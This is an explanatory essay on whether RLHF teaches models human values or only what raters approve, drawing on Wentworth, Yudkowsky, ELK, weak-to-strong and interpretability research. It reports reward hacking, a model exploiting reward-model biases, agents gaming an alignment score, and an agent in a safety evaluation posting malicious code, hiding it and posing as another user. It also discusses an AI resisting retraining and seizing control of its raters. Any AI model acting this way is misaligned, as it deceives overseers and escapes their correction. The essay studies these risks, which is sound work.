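Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum covers the other outcomes x that o could affect. In the simplest version, each impact is the change in probability multiplied by what is at stake:

Impact(o, x) = [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] · [V(x) − V(not x)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination only because she wants to avoid flu. To add some invented numbers, suppose that staying well is worth 10 units more to her than having flu, and that she thinks the vaccine raises her chance of staying well from 80% to 95%. The vaccination is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units to her. Someone who knows what she believes and how much she dislikes flu can work this out without seeing her choose whether to get vaccinated.

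If many values derive from a few basic ones in this way, a learner has much less to find than everything people care about. De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, and cites neuroscience research in which expected-value calculations explain much of human motivation. The scorpion example supports this for values that derive from health or safety. It doesn't show how many basic values there are, and a love of burgers and a wish to preserve tigers may not derive from the same one.

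The same formula can describe a rater's preference for long answers. Suppose she values useful advice 4 units more than useless advice and places no value on length itself, but thinks a longer answer has a 70% chance of being useful and a shorter one 50%. The longer answer is then worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units more to her, and under the Bradley–Terry formula she picks it 69% of the time. If she learns that length makes no difference to usefulness, this added value drops to zero and she picks the longer answer half the time.

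A reward model can't represent any of this in a single score. De Font-Reaulx makes the same criticism of ordinary utility functions, which can show that Miriam values both the vaccine and her health, but not that she values the vaccine because of her health. A learner that represented those reasons could predict that the rater's preference for length would disappear once she was better informed, but it would need evidence about her beliefs as well as her choices.

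An AI would also need to know which preference to follow. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they falsely believe smoking is nearly harmless, and leaves the question open.

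## Would a capable model learn human values or learn what raters approve?

A language model that has a good concept of what people value in an answer very likely also has a concept of what raters approve, since human text is full of evidence about both. It could predict that the capital of Palau is Ngerulmud, and also that a hurried rater will prefer an answer that confidently names Koror. Preference training could make the model act on either concept.

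### Representing a concept and pursuing it

A model represents a concept if it uses the concept to make predictions, and pursues the concept if it aims its actions at it. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023) discusses this difference. Tyre imagines giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations, such as picnics and enjoyable camping trips. Wentworth expects the AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness, and thinks it could do so without any labels. But he expects its planning to aim at whatever process produced the labels rather than at happiness, because aiming at high ratings earns more reward wherever the two differ in training.

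Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. By Wentworth's account, he would expect the AI neither to form a human-like concept of happiness nor to pursue one.

In RLHF, if the reward model has learned what raters approve, a policy that aims at what people value will lose reward whenever the two conflict.

### The case for values

*Alignment By Default* describes how preference training might select the right concept anyway. The argument has four premises:

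1. Training for prediction gives a model a simple representation of human values.
2. Any data about what people want are only a proxy for their values.
3. The data are noisy enough to fit human values as well as they fit the process that produced them.
4. Using the existing representation of values is an easy way to score well, so training settles on it before finding anything better.

If all four hold, a crude dataset could give a better result than a precise record of what raters approve.

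The third premise, which is the most delicate, requires data good enough to single out values from other concepts but too poor to reveal how the rating process works. Wentworth calls this a window and says it may not exist. He expects most training objectives to miss it, because even a little data would distinguish those objectives from real values. Developers might still find an objective that works by trying many and keeping the models that seem to do what people want. But this selects for models that seem to work, and the main failure he expects is a system optimised to look right, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

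Wentworth gave this route a 10–20% chance of success if the first premise is true. Multiplied by the 70% he gave that premise, this comes to 7–14%, which matches his overall estimate of about 10% in the short term. He thought the long-term chance might be half that. The route still interested him because an AI that pursued people's actual values could help design its successors without passing on a distorted goal. He contrasted this with an AI that pursued the appearance of good behaviour, which would design successors that were better at deceiving people.

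### A concept that fits the labels better

A reader of the essay objected that a model good at predicting people will have a concept of human values but also concepts of what people say about values, probably a separate one for each of several groups. If the labels come from what people say, these concepts will fit the labels better than the concept of human values does, and the more of these concepts the model has, the more likely one of them is to fit best.

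Wentworth agreed. He said this was why he expected the approach to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis was true, and that it was basically where his 10–20% had come from. The reader also suggested temporarily removing the model's concepts of what people say, which might be easier to find than values themselves, but doubted this would work.

Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters favoured complying with toxic requests. A narrow concept of what those voters like would therefore predict Arena's labels better than any concept of human values that people outside the site would recognise.

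Yudkowsky makes a more general argument in point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosts on its website. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Raters make systematic errors, which are regular and easy to describe briefly.
2. The best prediction of their choices therefore includes those errors.
3. A system that learns faithfully from the choices will give higher scores to answers that cause errors.
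4. A system that maximised those scores perfectly would kill the raters.

Yudkowsky stresses that the second step is a fact about the environment, not the learner, so a more capable learner would predict the errors more accurately rather than avoid the problem.

Evidence from preference data supports the first three steps in at least some cases. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked far fewer errors in authoritative texts than the researchers did, a mistake that can be described very briefly as "sounds sure, so seems right". The fourth step is a much stronger claim, and studies of length or tone can't establish it. Wentworth also points out that it describes what would happen if an AI optimised hard for ratings, and leaves open whether training would produce such an AI. MIRI's researchers argue for that separately. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) lists as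 a key claim that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

### How many comparisons would it take?

An initial advantage for the concept of values may not last long. Suppose, using invented figures, that a learner has two explanations of its labels. One is that raters choose the answer that people value, and the other is that they choose whatever they approve of at a glance. Both explanations allow for random slips in 25% of choices. They make the same prediction for 98% of pairs and opposite predictions for the other 2%. The labels in fact follow approval, but the learner initially favors the values explanation by odds of 1,000 to 1, perhaps because the concept of values is simpler.

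Pairs on which the explanations agree don't change the odds. On a disputed pair, the label matches approval 75% of the time and multiplies the odds by 3 in its favour. The other 25% of the time, it multiplies them by 3 in favour of values. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into sums, so the average shift towards approval on a disputed pair is 0.75 ln 3 − 0.25 ln 3, or 0.5 ln 3. Since only 2% of pairs are disputed, each comparison contributes on average

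0.02 × 0.5 × ln 3 ≈ 0.011 nats

The head start is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (units of evidence measured in natural logarithms). About 630 comparisons cancel it, and only about 13 of those are disputed pairs. After another 630 comparisons, the odds will typically be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of approval.

| Share of pairs in dispute | Comparisons that cancel odds of 1,000 to 1 | Comparisons that cancel odds of 1,000,000 to 1 |
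|---|---|---|
| 2% | 630 | 1,260 |
| 0.1% | 12,600 | 25,200 |
| 0% | Never | Never |

Better raters, who leave fewer pairs in dispute, help far more than a larger head start. But preference datasets are large. Even if only 0.1% of pairs were in dispute, values would need a head start of more than a billion billion to one to stay ahead after the 77,000 Skywork comparisons that Christian and colleagues used.

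The same arithmetic gives a rough picture of Wentworth's window. Suppose a third possible explanation is that raters always prefer the longer answer. This is simpler still, so it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 over values, but it gets 30% of pairs wrong where values and approval agree. The window would then run from about 42 comparisons, when values overtake length, to about 630, when approval overtakes values.

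More random noise raises both ends of the window. If raters err 40% of the time, it runs from about 280 comparisons to about 4,260. A dataset of 2,000 comparisons would be too large with 25% noise but about right with 40%, which fits Wentworth's suggestion that bad data could help. But the upper end is still about 15 times the lower, because noise slows the learning of values as much as the learning of approval. A large enough dataset will still overshoot the window unless raters are purely guessing.

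### Why real training may differ

The example assumes an ideal Bayesian learner that considers exactly these explanations, has the correct rate of rater error, and gives every label its proper weight. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which doesn't keep a list of explanations. It repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, and can leave the network using a mixture of concepts.

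Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two features, one for what people value and one for what raters approve. Both weights start at zero, and the data are the same as before, with 2% of pairs in dispute. There are 49 times as many undisputed pairs, so the score gap on them initially grows 49 times as fast. When that gap reaches 1.0, the disputed pairs are still almost tied, with a gap of about 0.06 in favour of the raters' choice. With enough training, both gaps approach ln 3, or about 1.1, and the weight on values falls back towards zero.

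A developer who stops training early would therefore get a model that uses both concepts about equally. If the model started with more weight on values, it could rely mainly on values for longer. Nobody knows which concept would have the advantage in a large network, so the 630 comparisons illustrate how little a strong prior can matter but are not a forecast.

A policy could also exploit raters' errors without pursuing their approval. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, which is earning high reward through actions the designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on that. In one experiment, a simulated boat learned to earn points by spinning in circles, though it had no concept of a reward. A policy could similarly learn a habit of writing long, confident answers without using any concept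 of a rater. Such a habit can do harm, but it gives the policy no reason to look for new ways to fool people.

Meinke describes the opposite case, which is harder to detect. A model works out that it could pass a programming test by writing the expected results directly into its code, predicts that a grader would probably catch this, and solves the problem properly. It behaves as intended, but for the wrong reason. A rater who saw only its answer would give that answer the same label as one from a model that was simply trying to solve the problem.

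### Robustness to noisy labels

Critics of point 20 reply that neural networks cope well with bad labels. Networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, still performed well when researchers added 20 random labels for every correct one. If networks can learn from such data, a few biased ratings might reduce performance slightly rather than cause a disaster.

The correct digit is still the most common label after the random labels are added, so a network that gives its single most likely answer will be right. Twenty labels drawn at random from ten digits add about two for each digit. Together with its original correct label, the correct digit has about three, and every other digit has about two.

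The same experiments also tested biased noise, in which the wrong labels favoured particular digits. Networks still performed well as long as the correct label was the most common. When one wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. A critic of point 20 still took the results as evidence against it, because errors can be frequent and easy to describe without doing much harm. This is a fair objection for errors that affect a minority of each image's labels, but Yudkowsky's argument depends on cases in which most raters choose the wrong answer, and the network would then learn that answer.

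Preference data can contain both kinds of error. In the example above, 25% of labels are random slips. The better answer still wins 75% of the time on undisputed pairs, but the worse answer wins 75% of the time on the disputed 2%. A reward model that learned these odds exactly would rank the worse answer higher in every disputed pair. If both answers were equally likely before training, the trained policy would favour the worse one by about 59,000 to 1 with β at 0.1.

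### Small errors and distant ones

Tyre accepts that ratings are biased but asks why a reward model that is a little off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. Wentworth agrees that an approximation is fine as long as it is roughly accurate everywhere, but he thinks human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations. He objects to the word "bias" because it suggests that the data are nearly right.

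A reward model's errors are tolerable if they are small on every answer. If its score is always within 0.1 points of an answer's true quality, the highest-scoring answer is at most 0.2 points worse than the best one available, however many answers the policy searches through.

Suppose instead that the score is exactly right for 9,999 answers in 10,000, but the remaining one contains a convincing falsehood that earns it 20 undeserved points. The average error is only 0.002 points, far smaller than 0.1. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers, the chance that any of them contains the falsehood is 0.6%. With 100,000 answers, at least one almost certainly does, and it will probably be picked. A test on ordinary answers would make this second reward model look better than the first.

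The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model offers only a little protection in this case. If the policy moves all its probability to an answer that the reference model writes once in 10,000 times, the penalty is β ln 10,000. That is 0.92 points when β is 0.1, far less than the undeserved 20 points. The penalty works better against answers that the reference model would almost never write.

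Tyre isn't convinced that all such failures involve strange situations. At 20, Tyre tried to read more pages a day and predictably drifted towards lighter books. Raters' preference for padding, where they have one, is similarly ordinary. Tyre and Wentworth also discuss how poorly people judge their own experiences, and Wentworth gives the example of a theme park where the queues take up 95% of the visit but perhaps 30% of what he remembers. A commenter on the dialogue adds that most people, asked how much society should spend to save one child with leukaemia, would say there is no limit, and that taking this answer literally would be dangerous.

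The approximation may not need to hold everywhere. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Tyre similarly says that errors in situations that never arise are harmless, but adds that developers can't predict which situations a much more capable AI will encounter or create.

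### What pursuing approval could mean after training

Wentworth worries about an AI that has learned to pursue its concept of the rating process and then gains new options. During training, writing a good answer may be the surest way to get a high rating. Once the AI has the new options, what it does depends on what its concept refers to. If the concept refers to the raters, the AI could force them to press the approval button. If it refers to the database that stores the ratings, the AI could fill the database with approvals. If it refers to what a person would say after seeing a few images of the world, the AI could arrange what the cameras show and neglect everything else.

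Tyre replies that training would penalise anything like this, because raters who saw a simulated AI imprison simulated people would mark it down heavily. Wentworth answers that an AI with a detailed model of its training would know that the real raters were outside the simulation. It would leave the simulated people alone because the real raters would object, and training would reinforce that reasoning. Once it could reach the real raters, the same reasoning would favour controlling them. The AI wouldn't need to plan ahead or hide anything during training, since it would be pursuing high ratings all along.

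This argument depends on the AI having an accurate model of its own training and using that model to choose its actions. It wouldn't apply to a policy that had merely learned to sound confident.

### Would early, simpler concepts last?

Tyre's best objection is that an AI won't have a detailed model of raters early in training. "Don't hurt people" is a simpler idea than "do whatever this rating process would score highly", so it could shape the AI's motives first. By the time the AI understood the rating process, it might already care about people and have a reason to protect that motive. Tyre pictures an AI that learns to predict raters' errors and conforms to them so that training won't change its values.

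For this to be safe, the AI must generalise by just the right amount. From examples in which stabbing, shooting and freezing people are bad, it has to learn that violating anyone's body is bad. If it generalises too little, it may avoid only the methods it saw in training and use a new one. If it generalises too far, it may conclude that what the examples have in common is that raters disapproved of them. Tyre also recognises that every reward the AI receives is at least as consistent with pursuing ratings as with any simpler motive, so the simpler motive may disappear in the limit of training. The Bayesian example makes this difficulty precise.

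Wentworth responds by distinguishing urges, which produce useful behaviour directly, from planning towards a concept. He thinks a system is general roughly to the extent that it relies on planning. Humans still have many urges because we came to dominate the planet as soon as evolution made us capable of it, whereas developers may keep training an AI well past that point. Its early urges would then have less influence. But he accepts that the outcome depends on how the AI becomes capable. If its decisive gains came after training, for example because someone found a better way to prompt it, more of its urges might survive.

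Neither Tyre nor Wentworth claims to have settled this. Tyre observes that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, seemed quite general yet probably worked more like a pile of overlapping rules of thumb than a planner. Wentworth calls his own claim very rough. The gradient-descent example above gives Tyre some support, because the influence of values fades slowly when disputes are rare, but it does still fade.

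### The human simulator

A related problem arises even when nobody has to define human values. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report information that it has and people can't see. In the main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the video can still show the diamond after it is gone. The AI's predictions may depend on information about the tampering, so developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

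People supply the training answers by watching the video. Two very different reporters would match those answers:

- A direct translator finds what the AI knows about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator using two networks of beliefs, the AI's and the human's. The direct translator maps the AI's beliefs about hidden causes onto the human's. The human simulator translates only the observations, then infers the rest as the human would.

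The two reporters give the same answers in cases that people judge correctly, so data containing only those cases can't distinguish them. This corresponds to the 0% row of the table above, where the learner's starting preference decides the outcome. If the training data include cases where the tampering fooled the person, the labels favour the human simulator. ARC thought that giving the person more time or AI assistance was unlikely to solve the problem in general, and that developers would need to look at how the reporter computes its answers.

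The starting preference could favour either reporter. If the AI's concept of a diamond is close to ours, translation might be easy, while simulating a person takes extra work. But if the AI understands the world in terms very unlike ours, simulating a person could be simpler. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers proposals that try to exclude human simulators by checking whether a reporter helps with predicting people, but argues that a deliberately scrambled simulator could evade this check. If human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, even the scrambled version could still be the simpler and faster of the two, so training might select it. These worst-case arguments are meant to find where a method could fail, and they don't estimate how likely ordinary training is to produce a simulator.

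Preference training is a close parallel. A reward model that gives the confident answer about Palau a high score is predicting what a person would conclude from it, even if the underlying language model represents the right capital. Tyre asks whether the problem would go away if raters knew everything the AI knew. Wentworth thinks that might make ratings safe enough, but sees two complications. First, values and approval would then agree throughout training but could still differ afterwards. Second, developers who could read an AI's knowledge that well would do better to point its planning directly at the right concept than to train it on ratings.

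### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, now considers the problem urgent. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, described RLHF as a temporary measure that rewards AI systems for high scores instead of teaching them to help people, and the systems are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in another of the lectures that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

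His most vivid example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid its actions and created a second identity, posing as a user, to argue that the request was reasonable. By Wentworth's argument, a system that pursues scores would manipulate people in this way to get a result. But the agent was trying to complete an assigned task, and modern agents also train on tasks that a program checks, so the episode doesn't show that preference comparisons taught it to behave this way.

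Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that fixing the flaws that models exploit and building better graders would work for the next few generations of models. But he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Better graders reduce the share of pairs on which approval and value conflict, but a more capable policy is better at finding the conflicts that remain.

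## What have experiments shown about which of the two is learned?

To find out whether a model has learned what people value or what raters approve of, researchers need cases where the two conflict and an independent way to tell which answer is better. Ordinary preference data rarely provide both. Most experiments therefore use substitutes, such as a small model in place of the fallible rater, or questions of fact in place of questions of value.

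### Evidence that models recover the intended concept

OpenAI researchers tried the small-model substitute in 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. If the larger model learns the task itself, it should beat its supervisor. If it learns to predict the supervisor, it should do no better. They measured

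share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model when it trains on correct labels. With a supervisor at 60%, a ceiling of 90% and a student at 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Across 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap between their weak supervisor and the same model trained on correct labels. With the weakest supervisor, the largest student recovered only about 25%. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's label, raised this to nearly 80%.

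Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This seems to count against Yudkowsky's argument that a more capable learner will predict its raters' errors more accurately. But Burns and colleagues point out that little in their models' training would have taught them what a small language model gets wrong. Future models will have been trained on a great deal of human writing, so they may imitate human errors much more easily.

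The method did badly on reward modelling. Students that learned from a small reward model's labels usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. An extra round of training on the text of the answers, without the raters' choices between them, raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Neither the poor result nor the improvement is much evidence about the learning of values, because the "correct" labels were human choices from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. A student that recovered the whole gap would predict the choices of OpenAI's raters as well as a model trained directly on them, so it would also reproduce any preference those raters had for padding.

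Later work has raised the figure for chat data, at least in small models. In 2026, two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap between a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Claude agents raised this to 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. The agents also gamed the score in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines related cases where a student improves on the comparisons it trained on but not on a different set of preferences.

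### Right answers inside models that give wrong ones

A model may have learned more from faulty labels than its output shows. Researchers can check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. On some of Burns and colleagues' language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels scored 72% on the original large model and 78% after the model had trained on the weak supervisor's faulty labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the faulty labels had therefore made the right answers easier to find inside the model, and the probe was right more often than the model's own output.

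In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this by building 12 sets of questions, each with a rule that produces plausible mistakes. In one set, the model has to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the faulty rule depends only on whether the second sentence contains words such as "not" or "never". This is one of the annotation artifacts that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI.

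The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow the faulty rule when it contained Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's, where the model's output followed the rule. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best kind of probe averaged 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87, so the best kind recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores. On the task with the annotation artifact, it recovered 86%.

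This is good evidence that a model can represent the truth while its output follows a systematic error. It is weaker evidence about preference training, because these models also trained on correct answers and the name in the prompt showed which kind was wanted, whereas raters' errors aren't marked. The probes also needed correct labels for the easy questions. Mallen and colleagues tested two methods that didn't rely on labels in the same way. These recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 36% and 15% when fitted to all the questions, including Bob's.

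### Doing without human labels

If a pretrained model already has the right concept, developers may not need raters to teach it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this idea with a method that searches for labels a pretrained model finds coherent. (Wen also led the 2024 study of models that mislead evaluators.) The method tries to maximise

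U = α · Σ log P(label of example i | example i, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets the sum's weight. The last term rules out contradictory labels, such as A being better than B and B being better than A. Suppose the examples are "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each. If the model has an ordinary concept of harmlessness, each label is easy to predict from the others when the first two examples are marked true and their reversals false.

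The search usually starts with eight random labels. It adds or revises one label at a time, keeps changes that raise U, and occasionally accepts one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on different labels.

| Task | Correct labels | Ordinary human labels | Labels the model found |
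|---|---|---|---|
| Check solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Tell true claims from common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Pick the more helpful and harmless answer | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The questions about misconceptions are the most relevant factual test here. Labels based on common false beliefs would also be fairly coherent, so the search could have settled on those. Instead, its results were almost as accurate as those from training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues could not rule out that Llama had seen these questions in pretraining, though they give reasons to doubt that this explains their results.

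The preference result is harder to interpret. The human training labels came from one rater per pair, while the test used the majority vote of four. A method that avoids one rater's random errors could gain 2.5 points on this test even if it reproduced every habit that all four raters share.

The researchers also tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet. They built one reward model from 5,000 comparisons that the pretrained model had labelled and another from production-grade human labels, then trained an assistant with each. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

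However, the scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus. If that reward model had learned raters' habits, an assistant with the same habits would score well. The experiment shows that a pretrained model already contains a concept of a good answer that can largely replace human labels, but not whether that concept is closer to what people value or to what they approve of at a glance.

The method also failed when Wen and colleagues invented a rater who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only to judge which poem was better. The model matched the rater's preferences no better than chance. This limit partly protects against rater artifacts, because a method that never consults the raters can't pick up a quirk unique to them. But a liking for long or confident answers is common in human text, so a pretrained model could easily find it coherent.

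The later paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) supports this concern. It proves that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generates the data. If the model's judgments of answer quality are skewed, as with the leanings that reward models inherit from Llama or Gemma, nothing in the coherence objective corrects the skew.

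*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several methods for getting answers that people can't supply. All of them performed worse when the data contained a prominent feature unrelated to truth. They were also often overconfident on normative questions, which is worrying if they are to be used to extract values. Combining methods helped with some of the misleading features but did not solve the problem. Without correct labels, a developer might not notice the failure.

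### Evidence that models learn the rater

How well a student resists its supervisor's mistakes depends heavily on how easy those mistakes are to copy. Burns and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of wrong labels fixed and changing which examples were mislabeled. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With errors from a weak model, they often improved at first and then began to copy the errors. When all the wrong labels were on the longest texts, students learned the pattern much faster.

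That last case is probably the closest in the study to a rater artifact, since a rule about length is very easy to learn. The researchers reversed the labels of long examples, though, which isn't quite the same as favouring the longer of two answers. The result still supports Yudkowsky's claim that a learner will pick up simple, regular errors.

In a more extreme version, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to each prompt, followed by the question "What do you think?" The student could then match its training labels by repeating the verdict. The average share of the gap it recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the added reward for confidence, the average share fell from about 80% to 4.6%, though results varied a lot between tasks.

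The student in this experiment resembles the human simulator in ARC's diamond story, except that it is given the rater's choice in its prompt. A real policy has to predict that choice, which is somewhat difficult. The experiment suggests that if prediction became very easy, the student's better knowledge of the task would do little to stop it from copying the rater's choice.

Students drifted towards copying the supervisor in the reward-modelling test too. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about five percentage points to the share of the gap recovered, but the developer would need correct labels to identify that moment. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that too much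 training makes the strong model overfit the weak labels.

One would expect this rise and fall from Wentworth's window, but it is not direct evidence that such a window exists for human values, because the "correct" answers were again raters' choices and a small model made the errors.

None of this shows that a student thinks about its supervisor, since it may just learn that long texts get the opposite label. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing a model that pursues approval itself. Researchers at Anthropic taught a model about biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit.

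Learning a set of habits would not explain this behaviour. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned something like "do whatever reward models score highly" and applied this to new cases. But the researchers designed the training to produce that objective, supplied the concept of a biased reward model, and described the biases. The study shows that a language model can generalise in this way, but not how often ordinary preference training produces this result.

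### What moves the score inside a model

In behavioural experiments, researchers have to use a model's answers to infer what it learned. Sparse autoencoders offer a more direct look because they can find describable features in a model's internal activity, as well as in text embeddings, where Movva and colleagues applied them.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, froze two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and trained only a small add-on that turns such features up or down. The add-on could therefore learn from preference data only by adjusting these features. An AI model used the features' descriptions to sort them into style features, such as punctuation and list formatting, and alignment features, such as honesty, safety and flattery. The researchers then disabled the add-on's control over each group and measured how much worse it fitted the preferences.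 In the table, a lower loss means a better fit.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before preference training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss with the trained add-on | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss with alignment features disabled | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss with style features disabled | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss after retraining without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Disabling the style features raised the smaller model's loss by 2.54, while disabling the alignment features raised it by 0.05. Because the groups differ in size, Ferrao and colleagues divided each increase by the number of features in the group. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one. They call this greater reliance on style "style-hacking".

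The name may be an overstatement. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, which an AI labeled, so the add-on may have learned an AI judge's taste rather than a human rater's. A general collection of answers may also contain few pairs in which one answer is honest and the other isn't. Honesty could then matter a great deal to the judge and still do little to lower the loss, for the same reason that PRISM couldn't reveal which holidays people prefer.

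The last row of the table gives the results after the researchers retrained the add-on without access to the style features. The larger model still achieved about 96% of the original reduction in loss, compared with 70% for the smaller one. So the larger model's first add-on relied on style, but the model could apparently have fitted the preferences almost as well without it. Both retrained models also scored higher on a test of truthfulness, the smaller by four points and the larger by less than one.

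That conclusion depends on whether the style features were actually removed. Ferrao and colleagues checked the AI's sorting against one person's judgement of 300 features per category. In the larger model, the AI had missed 44 of the 67 features that the person considered stylistic, so the retrained add-on could still use many of them. In the smaller model, the person disagreed with the AI on 22 of the 49 features it had labelled alignment-related. The researchers report that style features still mattered more under their worst-case assumptions about wrongly included features.

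The trained models were also badly damaged. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 53% to 7% in the smaller model and from 76% to zero in the larger. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 35% to 0.2%, and its writing became incoherent. Full preference training without the add-on left the larger model's mathematical ability intact but cut the smaller one's accuracy to 4%, so such a collapse can happen without the add-on. The experiment shows which features helped fit the labels, but because the models were so damaged, it is a doubtful guide to what an ordinary policy learns.

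### Discourse markers instead of bullet points

A second study, *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), used the same source of preferences and found a different kind of style. It measured how often each feature was active in chosen and rejected answers, then took the 50 features of Gemma-2-9B most associated with chosen answers and the 50 most associated with rejected ones. An AI model sorted these and 50 random features into four categories.

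| Category | Linked to chosen answers | Linked to rejected answers | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse, such as polite openings and requests for clarification | 28 | 34 | 15 |
| Content | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Grammar | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Discourse markers dominated both lists. Structural features were no more common there than in the random sample, whereas Ferrao and colleagues' style category includes a lot of formatting. Only one feature across both lists was directly about safety, representing questions or statements about illegal or harmful activities. It had the second-strongest association with rejected answers.

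Some of this pattern comes from the method, which ranks features by their average effect over many prompts. A polite opening can appear in an answer to almost anything, but a feature for correct medical advice matters for only a few questions and so has little chance of reaching the top 50. Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge that averaging favours common, reusable signals. They also warn that nobody systematically checked the AI's descriptions. The study is decent evidence that manner separates chosen from rejected answers, but it can't show that raters care less about substance.

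Both studies used AI labels. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs, 2024) instead examined a reward model trained on the human choices in HH-RLHF. The model's score rose when the assistant told the user "You're right" and admitted being wrong, and fell sharply for web addresses and for "I don't know". In one test where "I don't know" was the intended answer, the model scored it lower than an irrelevant sentence about Paris.

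A commenter looked for the source of these habits in the training data. When only one of two answers contained a web address, that answer lost 940 times out of 1,139, or 83%. When only one contained "I don't know", that answer lost 230 times out of 395, or 58%. The preference against "I don't know" is another slight tendency in human choices that appears to have become a strong one in a reward model. It may not have been a dislike of honesty, since a rater could reasonably prefer an answer that contains some information to one that doesn't.

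Riggs also found features for staying on topic and for correct grammar, so the reward model had learned more than quirks. It was a weak model even for its time, and Riggs doubts that a reward model for ChatGPT would be as crude. Disabling the suspect features usually narrowed the difference in scores without closing it, so they explained only part of it.

### What interpretability can deliver

These tools are good at finding features that change a score, but much less useful for establishing why a model acts as it does. A model could use a feature for "what this reader will like" either to please the rater or to explain something clearly. Finding the feature shows that the model represents the reader's reaction, but not what the model does with it.

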